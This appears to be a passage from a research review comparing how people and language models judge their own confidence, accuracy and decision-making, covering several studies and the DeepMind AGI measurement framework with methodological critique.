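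Inferring confidence from choices doesn't avoid the problem, because choices also depend on attitude to risk. zxsimon's blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* proposes betting games in which a model answers or abstains and stakes money on the decision. With suitable payoffs, the tester can work out the confidence behind each bet, but only by assuming a rational player who cares only about the average payoff. Someone who hates losing will decline more bets and look less confident than she is. To measure attitude to risk separately, the tester could give both groups some bets with stated odds before the main test.

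The payoffs also affect what counts as a mistake. Steyvers and Peters point out that apparent overconfidence or underconfidence in people can be the best policy, depending on their rewards and goals. If a study pays people for accurate ratings but only asks the model for its confidence, a difference in bias may reflect the incentives.

Lin suggests naming a score after the behaviour it measures unless there is evidence that it captures the same trait in people and models. "Accuracy gained after a request to check" is an awkward name, but it doesn't imply that both find their errors in the same way.

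### One ability or several?

Comparing people and models on trivia questions may reveal little about how they would compare on maths or vision. According to Steyvers and Peters, human metacognition seems to rely partly on processes and brain structures shared by perception, memory and other kinds of thinking, and partly on separate ones for each domain. The patients with frontal damage described earlier are an example of this separation, because their confidence suffered only for visual judgments.

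To test for a general ability, researchers measure the same people in two domains and see whether those who monitor well in one also do so in the other. A low correlation is hard to interpret because the scores are noisy. The correlation we should expect to observe is

true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2),

where reliability is the share of the variation between people that isn't noise. If both scores have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfectly general ability would produce a correlation of only 0.5. Longer tests are the main remedy.

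For models, the equivalent study needs many different models. Twenty runs of one model would show only whether its random fluctuations in the two domains are correlated. One model's scores in several domains can still show where its confidence is reliable. Upreti and colleagues report that in MIRROR, the test of sixteen models mentioned earlier, self-knowledge often failed to transfer across domains. A tester should therefore profile a model separately in each domain before averaging any scores.

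### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents the most prominent plan for comparing models with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match the full range of human thinking. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, including metacognition, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several faculties.

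The framework splits metacognition into three parts. Knowledge covers what a system knows about its limits, learning, memory and habits, which by the framework's own account could count as ordinary knowledge about the world. Monitoring covers confidence, judgments of learning, noticing errors and judging where information came from. Control covers correcting errors and choosing how to learn. These categories are close to Flavell's and to Nelson and Narens's, but the framework deliberately looks at what a system can do, not how it does it. A high score could therefore support the claim that a system tracks whether it is correct and uses that information in its behaviour, but not the claim that it has second-order representations.

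Burnell and colleagues propose a human baseline from a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. People and models would get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools, on unpublished tasks that an independent party has checked. Each model's score in a faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms, with an estimate of uncertainty.

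This is a much better baseline than the few volunteers in many studies, but the protocol does not match people and models on accuracy. A model could therefore rank high on calibration mainly because it answers more questions correctly than most people do, as in the earlier trivia example.

The paper contains only hypothetical profiles and names metacognition as one of the areas where existing tests have large gaps. To help fill these gaps, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition in March 2026 on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. The competition offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in five areas, including metacognition, and results were due on 1 June. zxsimon's team entered a metacognition test but won for a set of strategy games in the executive functions category. Five people tried the games and found them easy, which is a useful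 check but far from a representative sample.

*Humanity's First Exam*, which followed in November from some of the same researchers, measures reliability on simple tasks, not metacognition. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt. But on average, they succeeded consistently across repeated runs and closely related versions for only 85.8% of the question families. A test of metacognition that runs each question once would miss this inconsistency, which a model's confidence ought to reflect.

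### A profile built from human differences

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its ten components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests by whether the same people tend to do well on them. The paper uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and each component contributes up to 10% of the total score.

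Their list does not include metacognition, and the nearest item is retrieval precision, which means recalling facts without making things up. A model can achieve this by knowing more or by recognising when it doesn't know, and only the second requires monitoring.

The theory also describes how abilities vary between people, and models may not vary in the same way. Lin cites a study in which personality questionnaires designed for people lost their expected structure when models answered them. Items grouped mostly by the direction in which they were scored. Ability tests might keep their structure better, but researchers would have to test this.

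GPT-5's total score was 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. A model with middling scores on all ten components could have the same total.

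## What comparisons of people and models have found

Few studies have given people and language models the same test of metacognition, and most of those asked only for confidence ratings. These studies cover a small part of the profile described above, and the newest models tested date from 2025.

### A coaching exam

In one of the first comparisons, *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent*, Pavlović, Krstić and colleagues (2024) wrote 20 questions in the style of the International Coaching Federation's exam for professional coaches. They gave the questions to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and to two people who had recently passed the real exam. Each question described a situation and four possible responses. The test-takers picked the best and the worst response and rated their confidence in each choice.

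The study concludes that the models did better than the people on all its measures of metacognition. But both groups identified every best response, so the result depends on their answers about the worst ones. The two people got 30% of those right and were overconfident by 74 percentage points, while the models got 40% right and were overconfident by 21 points on average. The figures for people can't both be correct, because together they imply an average confidence of 104%. The models' average also combines opposite errors, since Claude 3 Opus was overconfident by 64 points and Llama 3 was underconfident by 23.

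The exam may also have been flawed. One expert wrote the questions with help from GPT-4, which then took the exam, and also decided which answers were right. Two qualified coaches identified the worst response only slightly more often than the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the expert's answers may have been matters of opinion.

The instructions told everyone to reflect and explain in writing why they had chosen each confidence level. The models mostly explained why a response was good or bad coaching, for example by naming the professional standard it met. Pavlović and colleagues found no reflective comments in any of the models' or the two candidates' explanations. Only the expert made any, such as a doubt about whether to ask a client to imagine the worst case. The request to reflect therefore produced more answering from the two candidates as well as from the models, though two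 people are far too few to show how common this is.

### Football, Oscars, sketches and trivia

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five much larger comparisons, run between November 2023 and March 2025, each with between 106 and 502 Americans recruited online. One group predicted the results of professional football games, another predicted the winners of nine Oscars, and a third guessed what 20 quick sketches showed, as in Pictionary. The other two groups answered trivia questions with two options each. One group's questions were about popular culture, and the other's were about an unnamed university, such as whether its women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's.

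Everyone rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end estimated how many they had got right. In the last three studies, they also made this estimate beforehand, after a short practice round with feedback. The models did the same tasks through their ordinary chat interfaces, between 9 and 100 times each. The table shows averages, with the AUROC calculated separately for each person or run.

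| Task | Group | Right | Expected before | Estimated afterwards | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 61% | – | 59% | 0.62 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66% | – | 67% | 0.61 |
| | Bard | 57% | – | 66% | 0.62 |
| Oscars | People | 41% | – | 48% | 0.68 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 58% | – | 65% | 0.79 |
| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 68% | – | 68% | 0.63 |
| Sketches | People | 62% | 66% | 64% | 0.83 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 63% | 66% | 80% | 0.77 |
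| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 50% | 72% | 0.83 |
| Popular culture | People | 52% | 51% | 44% | 0.55 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 63% | 78% | 78% | 0.60 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45% | 67% | 75% | 0.62 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 64% | 68% | 0.66 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 67% | 62% | 0.57 |
| University | People | 52% | 60% | 56% | 0.57 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 54% | 76% | 76% | 0.55 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 59% | 67% | 0.57 |
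| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 63% | 68% | 0.53 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47% | 60% | 58% | 0.53 |

Neither group had an overall lead by these AUROCs. The models did better than people in four comparisons, worse in four and about the same in six. Cash and colleagues also pooled the answers of all the people, and of all the runs of each model, before calculating the AUROC. On that measure, the models did better six times and never worse, so Cash and colleagues suggest that the models may have a slight advantage.

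Scoring each person separately is fairer than pooling their ratings, because people use a confidence scale in different ways. If a cautious person gives 60% to answers she is sure of and a bold person gives 80% to his guesses, pooling their ratings makes both look worse at monitoring than they are. Runs of the same model usually differ less in how they use the scale, so pooling lowers the model's score less.

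The models did somewhat better at estimating their own totals. Their estimates were closer to their real scores than people's were in 13 of 24 comparisons, about as close in four and further off in seven. But a model can do well on this measure by giving a sensible estimate and hardly ever changing it. Nearly every week, ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would get about 67% of the football games right. Its estimates were off by 9.4 percentage points on average. With about 14 games a week, luck alone would put even a perfectly calibrated forecaster off by about 10 points. People were off by 15.7 points, largely because their estimates varied so much. ChatGPT's estimates may have reflected only how often sensible football predictions come true.

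The trivia results are weak evidence of how well people monitor themselves. One question asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season, and the actual number was 69. People got 52% of such questions right, and guessing would get 50%, so their AUROCs could hardly have been high.

The sketches provide the best comparison, because people and ChatGPT-4 were almost equally accurate and tended to find the same words hard (their accuracies across words correlated at 0.87). People's AUROC was significantly higher than ChatGPT-4's, at 0.83 against 0.77, although the difference was not significant after pooling. Gemini's AUROC of 0.83 deserves little weight. It identified only about 28 sketches in 600 attempts, and the researchers had to exclude 11 of its 30 runs because they contained no right answers.

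### Estimates after a bad performance

Gemini also showed the clearest failure to learn from experience. It predicted that it would identify 10 of the 20 sketches, identified about one, and then estimated that it had identified 14. ChatGPT-4 raised its estimate too, from 13.2 to 16.1, although it had identified 12.5. People lowered theirs from 13.1 to 12.9, and the average error in their estimates fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. Nobody received feedback on these 20 sketches, so people must have noticed for themselves how well they were doing.

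Cash and colleagues explain the difference with Koriat's mnemonic cues. They argue that a person remembers struggling with a drawing, while a model has no such experience to draw on. This is plausible, but their results include exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku lowered its estimates after both trivia tests and became more accurate each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimate also became more accurate after the popular-culture questions, whereas people became so pessimistic that they estimated a score below chance. The later experiments on Gemma 3 also found that a model can hold an internal evaluation of an answer and use it when rating its confidence.

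A simpler explanation may be that ChatGPT and Gemini based their final estimates on the many confident answers they had already given in the conversation. The researchers could test this by showing a model the same conversation with lower confidence ratings next to the same answers. If its final estimate fell, the model was probably relying on the earlier ratings.

Cash and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their study. Repeated conversations with one chatbot are not independent participants, and the study compared average people with some of the best models available. They suggest testing the models against experts. The models were the most advanced that companies offered for free at the time, but even the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now almost two years old.

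### General knowledge in three formats

A Japanese study is less favourable to models. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) gave 87 people 20 general-knowledge questions about Japan, each in three formats. For example, people named the country's largest lake, then said whether it was Lake Biwa, then chose it from four lakes. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. GPT-4 answered the same 60 questions 87 times.

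The table's last column gives the information measure described earlier, which is the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the confidence rating removed.

| Format | Group | Right | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | AUROC | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | People | 73% | 72% | 78% | 57% | 0.70 | 21% |
| | GPT-4 | 87% | 95% | 96% | 91% | 0.73 | 27% |
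| Four options | People | 73% | 70% | 77% | 51% | 0.76 | 27% |
| | GPT-4 | 88% | 97% | 96% | 99% | 0.40 | 9% |
| Open-ended | People | 52% | 56% | 74% | 36% | 0.81 | 37% |
| | GPT-4 | 78% | 93% | 96% | 85% | 0.78 | 29% |

People's average confidence stayed within 4 points of their accuracy, and it fell when the questions became open-ended and accuracy dropped. GPT-4's accuracy also dropped, by about 10 points, but its confidence stayed between 93% and 97%. Even when it got a question wrong in every run, its average confidence was above 75%.

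Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacks robust metacognition compared with people, or at least that its metacognition works very differently. The calibration results support the first conclusion, since taking GPT-4's "95%" literally would mean trusting it too much. The sensitivity results are less clear. The difference in AUROC between people and GPT-4 was not statistically significant on two-option or open-ended questions, and on the two-option questions GPT-4's ratings removed more uncertainty about whether an answer was correct than people's ratings did.

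GPT-4's AUROC of 0.40 on four-option questions means that it was more confident when it was wrong, but this score depends on very few questions. GPT-4 got an average of about 2.4 of the 20 questions wrong per run, with a standard deviation of only about 0.6. If its errors had fallen at random, the standard deviation would have been about 1.5. GPT-4 must therefore have missed mostly the same two or three questions every time, so 87 runs provide little more evidence about its sensitivity than a handful would. A different set of 20 questions could have produced a much higher AUROC.

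Another problem with the information scores is that the researchers divided each subject's ratings into high and low at whatever point made them most informative. With 20 answers, choosing the cut-off this way makes even useless ratings look somewhat informative. This affects both groups, so it matters less for the comparison than for the absolute figures.

People and GPT-4 also took the test under different conditions. People answered the open-ended questions first, then the two-option and four-option versions, so they could learn from the wording of earlier questions. That may be why they did as well with four options as with two. GPT-4 answered each question in isolation. The human participants were followers of two of the researchers on the social network X, so they may not resemble the public.

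The study appeared in March 2026 but tested GPT-4, a model from 2023. The human participants took the test in autumn 2023, and GPT-4 took it in December 2025. We can't tell from these results whether GPT-4's successors behave the same way.

### Predicting somebody else's memory

Huff and Ulakci (2025), in *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, compared how people and three versions of GPT judge the memorability of sentences. The study used sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each came after another sentence on either the same topic or a different one. Seventy-eight people read 22 such pairs and rated how memorable the misleading sentence was from 1 to 10. They then saw 44 sentences and said which ones they recognised.

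The models rated the same sentences 100 times each. The researchers calculated how well each set of ratings predicted which sentences people would recognise. A slope of zero means the ratings did not predict recognition.

| Ratings from | Same topic: slope (95% interval) | Different topic: slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People, about themselves | 0.167 (0.018 to 0.316) | 0.104 (0.005 to 0.202) |
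| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.013 (−0.147 to 0.172) | 0.044 (−0.087 to 0.175) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.026 (−0.143 to 0.194) | 0.016 (−0.108 to 0.139) |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 (−0.159 to 0.248) | 0.027 (−0.090 to 0.143) |

Only people's ratings predicted recognition significantly, but that alone doesn't show that people and models differ. The intervals overlap a great deal, and none of the six gaps between people and models is statistically significant if we treat the estimates as independent. The models may well have been worse at predicting recognition, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

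It is also doubtful that this tests a model's metacognition at all. The prompt asked the model how memorable a sentence was, and the researchers compared its rating with what people remembered. A model that did well would have shown that it understands human memory. The people in the study, by contrast, were predicting their own memory, and each knew things an outsider could not, such as whether their attention had wandered. Huff and Ulakci concede that the models' ratings are not based on any memory of their own, so a failure could come from a poor understanding of the user. The survey by Liu and colleagues nevertheless describes the study as a test of whether models can predict their own future memory.

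The study did not test how well one person's ratings predict what another person will recognise. If they predicted this no better than GPT-4o's ratings did, people's advantage would lie in judging their own memory, and the study would be evidence that people have privileged access to it. If they predicted it better, GPT-4o would be worse than a person at judging what people remember. Neither result would show whether GPT-4o can monitor itself. Testing that would require the model to predict its own later answers about material it had learned, as in the test with invented birthplaces described earlier.

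### Explaining one's own choices

The most recent models tested in these comparisons did best. In *Worth the Weight*, Cash and Oppenheimer had 436 people and several models choose between homes that differed in six respects, then report how much weight they had put on each respect. The researchers compared these reports with the weights implied by the choices.

GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's did. Reports from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched their choices as well as people's did or better. Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that models can be roughly as accurate as people about their own decision-making, but that this ability is recent.

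GPT-4o's poor result contrasts with that of Plunkett and colleagues, who found that the same model could report its weights fairly accurately. But they had trained it to have strong and unusual preferences, and its reports were still less accurate than the best human ones they cite.

A good match is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge here than in their experiment, because these preferences were not random. Most buyers prefer a cheaper home to a more expensive one, and a model could simply report that common preference. It could also have inferred the weights from its earlier choices if they were still in the conversation, just as a person might look back on the homes she picked. Another model that saw the same choices could serve as the outside observer.

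### How alike are the two?

Steyvers and Peters list several similarities between people and models. Both tend to be overconfident, can reach similar sensitivity, and attach roughly the same percentages to words such as "likely" and "probably". Training and feedback can improve the confidence judgments of both. Researchers have also proposed a similar basis for confidence in both. According to one theory, people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree, much as a tester can estimate a model's confidence from the agreement between its replies.

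The claim about similar sensitivity in this list comes from an earlier version of the study by Cash and colleagues, so the list does not independently support the findings above. Overconfidence may also have different causes in people and models, so a method that reduces it in one may not work in the other. Van Duijn and colleagues report that training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because the systems used to rate replies during this training give higher scores to confident ones.

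One difference Steyvers and Peters list is that models tend to confuse their own beliefs with someone else's. When a speaker says that something is "probably" true, models' estimates of how sure the speaker is depend more on their own opinion of the claim than people's estimates do. This would matter in studies like Huff and Ulakci's, which require a model to separate its own perspective from a human reader's.

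### Newer models, mostly without people

Research on the models of 2026 has mostly compared them with one another. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, described earlier, focused on GPT-4.1 nano but also tested GPT-5.5 and three other models. It reports an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.87 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.79 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.64 for GPT-5 nano. The first three got at least 94% of the cases right, so each of their scores depends on fewer than ten errors. GPT-5.5 has no AUROC, presumably because it made no errors to separate from its right answers. Comparisons with people will need questions hard enough that the newest models get some wrong.

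Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, collected yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 leading models on six sets of questions and checked whether models that differed in confidence also differed in performance. After they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, confidence was almost unrelated to performance. Mathematics appeared to be an exception because the reasoning models were trying to solve the problem before saying whether they could.

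So a model can score well on sensitivity just by recognising questions that are hard for every model, and people could do the same. In the Japanese study, people who were more accurate were also more confident, with a correlation of 0.53. But that figure combines the three formats, and people were less accurate and less confident on open-ended questions. That difference would produce a correlation even if nobody knew how they compared with others. Running Moran and Whiting's analysis on human answers would show whether people have individual self-knowledge that these models lack.

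### The profile, filled in

The table gives the averages from these studies for each component of the profile. A dash means that none of the studies measured that component in that group.

| Component | People | Models | What the comparison is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before answering | – | – | Cash and colleagues asked for one total in advance, not a rating for each question |
| Confidence afterwards (AUROC) | 0.55 to 0.83 | 0.40 to 0.83 | Six tasks, but the lowest scores come from near-guessing or a few repeated errors |
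| Bias | −8 to +7 points | −5 to +67 points | Six tasks; models from 2023 to early 2025 |
| Efficiency (M-ratio) | – | 0.65 to 0.90 | Three models on two-choice tasks, without people |
| Regulation through choices | – | Weak to moderate | Ackerman's games, without people |
| Error correction | – | Mixed | No matched human group with a plain second attempt |
| Learning from feedback | – | – | The main rounds gave no feedback |
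| Privileged access | – | Mixed | No study used the same outside observers for both groups |

Only two of the eight rows allow a direct comparison. The results on bias agree that models overestimate themselves more often than people do, and sometimes by far more, with the Claude models as partial exceptions. In their survey, Liu and colleagues see a conflict in these results because the models in the coaching exam were underconfident. But all five models were underconfident only when choosing the best response, where they answered every question correctly and so could not have been overconfident. When choosing the worst response, three of the five were overconfident.

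The studies reach different conclusions about sensitivity, but their results are fairly close. Cash and colleagues find people and models about equal, while Yoshizawa and colleagues find people better. Yet people and GPT-4 had similar AUROCs in two of the three Japanese formats, and people had a small lead over ChatGPT-4 on the sketches. A modest human advantage over the GPT-4 models of 2023 and 2024 would fit both sets of results. No newer model has been tested alongside people on these tasks, so it is unknown whether that advantage remains.

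Two studies reached different but compatible results on whether newer models do better. Cash and colleagues saw no sign that newer models were better at rating their confidence that an answer was right. *Worth the Weight* found a clear improvement between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but in identifying what influenced a choice.

Regulation has the least evidence of any part of the profile. No study here tested whether people and models decline the questions they would get wrong, or whether they correct more errors when asked to check their work than when they simply answer again. The think-aloud comparison described earlier counted how often people and models checked their work, but not how many mistakes they caught by checking. The large human baseline that Burnell and colleagues propose could fill several of these gaps if it included tasks that measure these abilities.

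Pavlović and colleagues asked both people and models to reflect, but had no comparison group that answered the same questions without being asked to reflect. A better design would randomly assign people to a reflection prompt or an ordinary prompt of the same length, and test a current model with both. This could show whether asking for reflection changes people's monitoring more than the model's.
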